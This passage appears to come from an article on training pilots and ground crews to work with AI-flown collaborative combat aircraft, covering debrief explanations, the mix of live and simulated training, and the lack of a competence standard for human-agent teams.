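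A false explanation in a debrief could do more harm than one in the cockpit, because pilots will carry it into every later flight. If ARCADE wrongly reports that a CCA turned to avoid a missile, the pilot may let the next faulty turn continue. Crews could guard against this by asking to see the recording behind each important answer and testing the explanation in a simulator. If the CCA did turn because of the missile, the pilot should be able to predict what it will do when the simulator shows it another one.

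### Live flying and simulators

Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, the Navy tactics instructor, argues that pilots need some live flying with CCAs before they will trust them in combat. TWZ reported that Jbeily compared this to the Navy's practice of having pilots fire real missiles on a test range, so that they are comfortable with the weapons "when game day comes". Jbeily also wants some of the training done in simulation, and says the right mix is still uncertain.

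Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, of the Air Force's acquisition office, wants people to make their errors in simulation before anyone risks "flesh and blood", Trevithick reported. The main advantage of simulation is that an instructor can produce rare failures on demand. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 500 sorties, a pilot who flies 100 sorties a year with CCAs has about an 18 percent chance of seeing it that year. In a simulator, the same pilot could face it five times in an afternoon without physical danger.

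Cropsey added that the simulator should be a seamless extension of real operations, not a separate system that lags behind them. For a CCA, that means running the same version of the agent as the aircraft. If the unit achieves its goal of overnight fixes, a simulator that is a week out of date will prepare pilots for an agent they no longer fly with. The simulated sensor data also has to be as noisy and incomplete as the real data, so Search's advice to compare the quality of the two applies here. An agent that looks dependable with clean data may act differently on a dusty or jammed battlefield.

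The evidence that training carries over from simulators is encouraging but limited. Helfrich said the first agents to fly on CCAs behaved as they had in the virtual environment, though the team was still learning about the effects of wind. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, 12 people who trained in simulation and were then tested with a physical robot did at least as well as those who stayed in simulation. But they only had to agree with the robot on which fires to put out, and an experimenter corrected its speech recognition errors. The result suggests that decisions practised in a simulator carry over to a real machine, but it is weak evidence about how crews would react to a jet turning toward them.

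The Army's Wingman crews liked the gun-aiming software in the simulator, but it wasn't accurate enough for the real robot, and more time in the same simulator would not have revealed the problem.

Live flying therefore seems most valuable for finding errors in the simulator. It also teaches things that are hard to simulate, such as joining formation with an uncrewed jet under g-forces. It adds less when the CCA is a hundred miles away, since the pilot would see much the same display in a simulator. Squadrons could do most of their failure training in simulators and use live sorties to check a sample of the agent's behaviour. Whenever a CCA acts differently in the air than in the simulator, engineers should correct the simulator before more pilots train on it.

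### No agreed standard of competence

The Army's gunnery standard sets a minimum score for each engagement, but there appears to be no agreed equivalent for working with an agent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the services to certify that operators have had training, but it doesn't set a score that would show they can predict what the machine will do or recover from its mistakes.

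Existing tests can't easily show whether a crew can work with automation. Two robot crews at Fort Carson passed every gunnery engagement even though the soldiers did many tasks by hand, so a high gunnery score isn't enough evidence of that skill. Counting hours flown with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) would have a similar weakness, because a pilot could fly 50 quiet patrols without ever having to decide whether a CCA's strange turn was a fault.

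Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, and colleagues have begun to address the problem by linking the main difficulties of working with uncrewed vehicles to the knowledge, skills and abilities needed to handle each one. They also suggest aids such as simulated crewmates for practice and guides for dividing tasks between people and machines. Instructors can use a list of skills to decide what to teach, but a training standard must also define how well crews need to perform each skill.

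A standard could include the prediction exercise, with a pass mark for each kind of task. It could also measure how quickly a crew overrides dangerous faults, how many good moves it cancels, and whether it can finish a mission after losing its robotic partner. A crew that overrides everything would stop every fault but fail the second measure, because it would also cancel every good move. Pass marks would have to differ between jobs, since a pilot flying close to a CCA needs to react faster than an operator watching a robot guard a road.

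Any qualification would also need a rule for when it expires. Pilots usually renew their qualifications at fixed intervals, but an agent can change twice in a week or not at all for a year. It would make more sense to retest a crew when an update changes the agent's behaviour in situations the crew is likely to meet.
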